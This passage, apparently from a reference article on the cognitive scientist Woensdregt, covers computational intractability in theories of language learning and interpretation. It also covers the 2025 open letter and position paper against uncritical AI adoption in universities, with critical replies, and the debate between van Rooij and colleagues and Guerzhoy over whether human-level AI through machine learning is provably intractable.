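Woensdregt and colleagues answer the first point in the 2021 paper by writing that their proofs apply to every kind of algorithm, including heuristics (rules of thumb), and that problems that are intractable to solve exactly are typically also hard to approximate well. The claim about algorithms is too broad, because the theorems do not rule out a heuristic that sometimes gives a wrong answer. The claim about approximation describes a general tendency, and none of the four theorems shows that it holds for lexicons.

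*When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?* (2012) is more cautious, accepting that heuristics may work when the possible causes of what someone observes are related in simple ways. When the relations are complex, as they often are in reasoning about other minds, a heuristic can get stuck on an answer far from the best one. Whether approximation is enough then depends on how complex language learning is.

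If people rely on a shortcut, the theory has to describe it, and a model of ideal Bayesian learners does not. Over many generations, learners who use shortcuts might end up with a different language from ideal learners, even if each individual comes close to the ideal.

The theory would also have to explain where the shortcut came from. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* makes this point about heuristics in general. Researchers who show that a heuristic performs well have usually chosen both the task and the environment, and its good performance there does not show that evolution or learning would have found it.

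The objection about easy cases has a similar answer, because a theory should specify what makes them easy. *Theory Before the Test* gives the example of an animal choosing where to forage. The general problem is intractable, but it becomes tractable if the animal considers at most five sites. A testable prediction is that the animal will do worse when there are more than five. Made this specific, the objection is a proposal for the kind of restriction that Woensdregt and colleagues are looking for.

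However, they go too far in claiming that there is no way to know whether small-scale results would hold at a realistic size. Researchers could run approximate simulations with steadily larger lexicons. If the results stayed the same, that would be some evidence, though not proof, that they hold more generally. Adolfi and colleagues accept that mathematical tricks and approximations can be useful in practice, but they object that researchers who use them only to shorten the run time treat a flaw in the theory as an engineering problem.

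Two papers from 2024 broaden this into advice on building theories. Adolfi and colleagues argue that cognitive scientists should look for conflicts between their theories and existing knowledge, such as the limits on computation, as actively as for new data. They warn against fitting a theory to the data first and repairing its other flaws later, because there may be no series of small repairs that leads to a good theory.

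In *Lessons for theory from scientific domains where evidence is sparse or indirect*, Woensdregt, Fusaroli and colleagues (2024) consider fields where data are hard to obtain, using the evolution of human cognition as their main example. Requirements such as tractability are especially useful in these fields because they can rule out theories that the available evidence cannot.

### Explaining how people understand "mask-shaming"

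Woensdregt applied this approach to flexible linguistic inference with Blokpoel, van Rooij and Martin. In a one-page conference abstract, *Challenges for a computational explanation of flexible linguistic inference*, Woensdregt, Blokpoel and colleagues (2024) set out what a model would have to satisfy: the core properties of the ability, the demands on a good explanation, and the limits of human cognition and the brain. They call these requirements a "force field" because some of them pull against each other. They do not propose a model yet.

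According to Woensdregt, understanding "mask-shaming" arguably requires knowledge of word meanings, how words combine, and the world. English compounds usually end with their main part, so mask-shaming is a kind of shaming. By analogy with "fat-shaming", it could mean shaming people for wearing a mask. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, people criticised others both for wearing masks and for not wearing them. To know which is meant, a listener needs to know about the pandemic and perhaps also the speaker's views.

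This example also shows how two requirements can conflict. Almost anything a person knows might matter for the next new word, so the theory has to allow for a very wide range of knowledge. But people understand new words too quickly to search through everything they know each time. A modeller could speed up the search by giving the model only a few facts about masks and the pandemic, but then the modeller, not the model, would have done the difficult work of finding what is relevant.

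The abstract does not mention language models, which can also interpret new expressions. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave several plausible readings of the invented phrase "a blonky gravimin", including a person who awkwardly and absurdly pretends to be serious.

Adolfi and colleagues caution that a model can imitate human behaviour through quite different mechanisms. In their view, researchers who want to use language models as theories of human language should also explain how both work and show whether each explanation respects the limits on computation. GPT-4o's answer therefore does not show how people understand "mask-shaming", but it does show that a machine can find plausible readings of at least some new expressions in a feasible amount of time. Researchers could study such a machine to find out what makes those cases easy.

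## Public criticism of AI in universities

In 2025 Woensdregt co-authored two public texts opposing the spread of chatbots and similar products in universities. Both have many authors, so their arguments are not Woensdregt's alone.

### The open letter

The first was an open letter of 27 June 2025 to the Dutch universities, the universities of applied sciences and their executive boards, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (Guest, van Rooij and colleagues, 2025). It has 31 named senders. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist in Woensdregt's department, comes first and van Rooij second. Woensdregt is the 26th. They call on universities to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies, and make five demands:

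- Resist the introduction of AI into the universities' own software, whether it comes from Microsoft, OpenAI or Apple.
- Ban AI for student assignments, just as universities ban essay mills (companies that write students' essays for money).
- Stop normalising AI hype and what the senders call the industry's "lies".
- Strengthen the freedom of staff to enforce these principles in their teaching and research, and on the computers they have to use for work.
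- Sustain critical thinking about AI, in discussions free of conflicts of interest from industry funding.

The case for the ban starts from the purpose of an assignment. A teacher sets an essay on the causes of the Dutch Revolt so that students practise writing one, not because anyone needs another essay on the subject. The senders argue that academic training should prepare students for problems nobody has solved before, rather than aim to solve problems as quickly as possible.

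They also object that language models are by design "unconcerned with truth", so even a correct answer is correct by accident and usually comes without citations. Third, they compare AI companies to the tobacco and petroleum industries, which also sold harmful products for profit, and warn that universities are giving away data to train models that are "not only useless to us, but also harmful".

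The ban does not depend on the claim that AI is useless, and would be harder to justify if that claim were true. Universities ban essay mills because the essays are good enough to pass. If chatbots wrote only bad essays, ordinary marking would deal with most of the problem.

The letter has 2,078 signatures, 1,919 of them verified. The signatories include a lawyer, a career coach and a director as well as academics and students, so the number does not measure opinion among university staff. The organisers emailed the letter to Radboud's executive board in July 2025. On 7 July 2026, Guest wrote on the letter's page that the board had still not replied.

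### The position paper

The preprint *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, released in September 2025, develops the letter's argument at greater length. Fifteen of its 18 authors, including Woensdregt, had also sent the letter. Guest, Suarez and colleagues begin by arguing that companies use phrases such as "generative AI" to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny. The letter makes the related point that "artificial intelligence" is properly the name of a field of study. Woensdregt works in a department with that name, and studying AI in this sense is consistent with wanting chatbots out of the classroom.

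The authors then reject several common ways of framing the debate, including the claims that universities must embrace the future, that students are all cheating, and that students all need to use AI. They also reject anthropomorphism (treating a program as if it were a person) and circular reasoning about AI systems. An example of circular reasoning, which is not theirs, is saying that a program can reason because it is a "reasoning model", and that it deserves this name because it can reason.

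They quote statements about AI from earlier decades to argue that the present excitement is not unique. The blog post *70 years of AI hype* (2025) calls these quotations the most striking part of the paper. One of them, from 1985, describes the culture of AI as "imperialist". This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but whether today's systems will disappoint too depends on what they can do.

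The preprint's abstract also objects that chatbots arrive with software updates and that staff and students "have had no say in it". Universiteit Leiden's *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia* (2026) reproduces the abstract to announce an online seminar on the paper. In Radboud University's news article about the preprint, *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest adds that large numbers of students would favour banning ChatGPT and similar tools. The article also reports that uncritical adoption goes against what "most" students and staff want, but it names no survey, and the large numbers Guest mentions need not be a majority.

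The comparison with tobacco is more specific in the article than in the letter. Guest explains that tobacco companies used university research they had subsidised to claim that their products were healthy. Van Rooij points out that the AI industry now funds much of the academic research on AI, which could distort the results in a similar way. The argument concerns who pays for research and would hold even if AI products turned out to be very useful.

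The paper also evaluates AI tools against five principles of research integrity: honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. If a researcher has a commercial chatbot sort 500 interviews by theme, for example, they can't explain why it put an interview under one theme and not another, and the company may replace the model before anyone repeats the study. This is a problem for transparency, and also for independence because the method belongs to a company.

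Guest and van Rooij's co-authors share the worry about skills expressed throughout the letter. Guest says in the article that students who learn through automation without learning how things work will not be able to solve problems when something breaks.

Guest and colleagues conclude that universities have a duty to counter the industry's marketing and to protect critical thinking, expertise and academic freedom. The journal *Digital Culture and Education* published the paper in 2026.

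Radboud also has a project with similar aims. According to Radboud University's *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)*, the project helps students, academics and professionals find ways of "resisting or reclaiming AI" in their own work. Its members teach the history and foundations of AI, and the School of Artificial Intelligence offers courses on AI's psychological, social and environmental harms. The project has its own interdisciplinary team, which does not automatically include everyone who wrote the position paper.

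### Critical use, learning and disability

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objected that the paper treats all use of AI as uncritical. In *Against the “Against”* (October 2025), a response written with ChatGPT's help for the blog Replication Index, Schimmack agreed that accepting AI output as a finished product is dangerous. But Schimmack argued that students can also use AI to question a statistical model, practise evaluating arguments, or get a first grasp of a difficult text before returning to the original. Schimmack, who is not a native speaker of English, also uses it to polish prose so that reviewers judge the ideas rather than the fluency.

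The end of the position paper gives this objection some support. Cognitive Bleed's *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation*, another critical response, quotes its closing lines: "We and our students can choose not to use these technologies." The position paper then compares this choice with quitting smoking and with smoking bans. Smoking has no recommended critical use, so the comparison leaves little room for the uses that Schimmack describes.

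However, careful use addresses only some of the paper's concerns. A student who checks every sentence of a chatbot's summary has dealt with its errors, but not with the chatbot's energy use, its developer's use of authors' work, or the industry's influence on research. Someone who objects to AI mainly for those reasons has no need to distinguish critical from uncritical users.

An earlier reply, the open letter *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (12 July 2025), focuses on learning and disability. It had one signature, from Rune Norderhaug, a researcher in Sausalito, California. The letter repeats two of the original five demands, on academic freedom and critical thinking, almost word for word, but opposes a ban. It compares using AI to taking notes, which frees working memory, and asks universities to protect disabled students' access to tools such as speech recognition and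 text-to-speech.

The point about disability is strong, because the original letter demands a ban on AI for assignments without mentioning exceptions. The comparison with notes is weaker, because a student taking notes still has to decide what matters in the lecture. Having a chatbot write the summary takes away that decision, which may be the part worth practising.

The original letter states without qualification that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning". It cites no study for this claim, although several works in its list of resources deal with AI and education. The claim also covers every use of AI, though a student who asks a chatbot to explain a mistake delegates much less of the work than one who asks it to write the whole essay.

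### The argument that human-level AI is intractable

The letter's senders also write that AI technologies "do not have the advertised capacities". Their list of resources includes *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a 2024 paper by van Rooij, Guest, Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich. Woensdregt is not an author, but the paper cites two of Woensdregt's papers, including the one on scaling up, as examples of what computational analysis can do for theories of the mind. Neither those citations nor Woensdregt's signature on the letter shows whether Woensdregt accepts the paper's argument about AGI.

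Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to use machine learning to build AGI, by which they mean AI with human-level cognition. Ingenia can collect error-free, unbiased examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human being can exist. The remaining question is whether Ingenia can find one in a feasible amount of time.

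They also set a very low standard for success. Suppose a situation allows 100 possible behaviours, and people might show two of them. A program that picks at random behaves like a person 2 per cent of the time. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better:

P(A(s) ∈ B_s) ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

A is the program and s is a situation. B contains all possible behaviours and B_s contains those that people might show in s, so |B_s| ÷ |B| is the 2 per cent. The required margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 ÷ nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the length of a situation's description. With d = 2 and a description of 100 binary digits, the margin is 1 in 10,000, so 2.01 per cent would be enough. Ingenia's method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of producing such a program isn't negligible.

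The proof that even this is intractable uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which can be illustrated with a factory that puts a red or green sticker on every product. An inspector can look at as many products as time allows and knows that either a short, fast program can predict every sticker from the serial number, or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing. A 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that finding out which is true is intractable.

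But if Ingenia had a fast learning method, the inspector could use it, treating serial numbers as situations and colours as behaviours. The inspector would run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new products. A perfect program must exist if the best of them clearly beat guessing, and almost certainly does not exist if none did. The inspector would then have a fast solution to an intractable problem, so Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method.

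Van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a feasible way of getting there. They consider it "astronomically unlikely" that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind. They call systems that appear human-like "decoys" and predict that rigorous testing will show them behaving quite differently from humans. In their view, the same applies to models of whole abilities such as language or reasoning.

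#### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. The factory can choose its colours by any rule that a computer can carry out quickly, including a cipher designed to look random. The proof therefore needs a learning method that works on any data a computer could quickly generate, whereas Ingenia needs one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. In recorded chess games, for example, nearly all the moves obey the rules of chess.

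The theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on some data, but it does not show that they all fail on human behaviour. Similarly, the seating problem is intractable in general, but a particular couple may have no trouble with their guest list.

Guerzhoy illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the ImageNet labels are substituted for human behaviour, the proof works just as well and would show that no program can feasibly learn to label the photographs, which programs learned to do more than a decade ago. With the same substitution, the proof would even rule out learning to tell light images from dark ones.

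"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" (2024) argues that real engineers face a harder task than Ingenia because real data are messy. Guerzhoy replies that the paper makes Ingenia's task easier in some ways but harder in another, because a real engineer does not need a method that works on every possible distribution of data. By this argument, the theorem sets no minimum on the difficulty of building AGI.

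A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour. It would also have to account for the built-in preferences of learning methods, which can make structured data much easier to learn. One possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms, perhaps including ones whose results no program could learn to predict. Guerzhoy points out that people usually need pen and paper for this. Learning may become easy if the data include their written steps. Failure to predict the result is weak evidence about AGI if the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a cipher.

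The objection defeats the claimed proof that AGI through machine learning is intractable. Guerzhoy acknowledges that it does not show such learning to be feasible, and the authors are still right that something can be possible in principle but unachievable in practice.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy repeats the objection and argues more broadly that if no feasible physical process could produce beings with human-level language, their evolution on Earth would have been exponentially unlikely, unless P = NP. This counts against claims that no process could feasibly produce human-level language. It has less force against the 2024 paper, which is about learning from examples of behaviour, because evolution produced human language without such examples.

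*Computational Brain & Behavior* published both the 2024 paper and, in 2026, Guerzhoy's objection. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have replied in print. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a 2026 Radboud University news article about her paper with Guest, van Rooij repeated that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

### Shared collaborators

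There is no known first-person account of how Woensdregt came to join the criticism, but many of the people involved had worked with Woensdregt before. Woensdregt, de Haan, van Rooij and Blokpoel wrote the 2021 paper on scaling up with two others, and all four also sent the open letter and co-wrote the position paper. De Haan and van Rooij also co-wrote the 2024 paper on AGI, as did Adolfi, who wrote with Woensdregt about theory building that same year. Dingemanse, whose project first brought Woensdregt to Nijmegen, sent the letter but did not co-write the position paper.

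Woensdregt plausibly joined through these colleagues, but the lists of names can't show whether the colleagues persuaded Woensdregt or everyone already agreed. The lists also don't show that research on intractability was the reason, since the letter's other senders include scholars of literature, law and education, and a researcher at an observatory.
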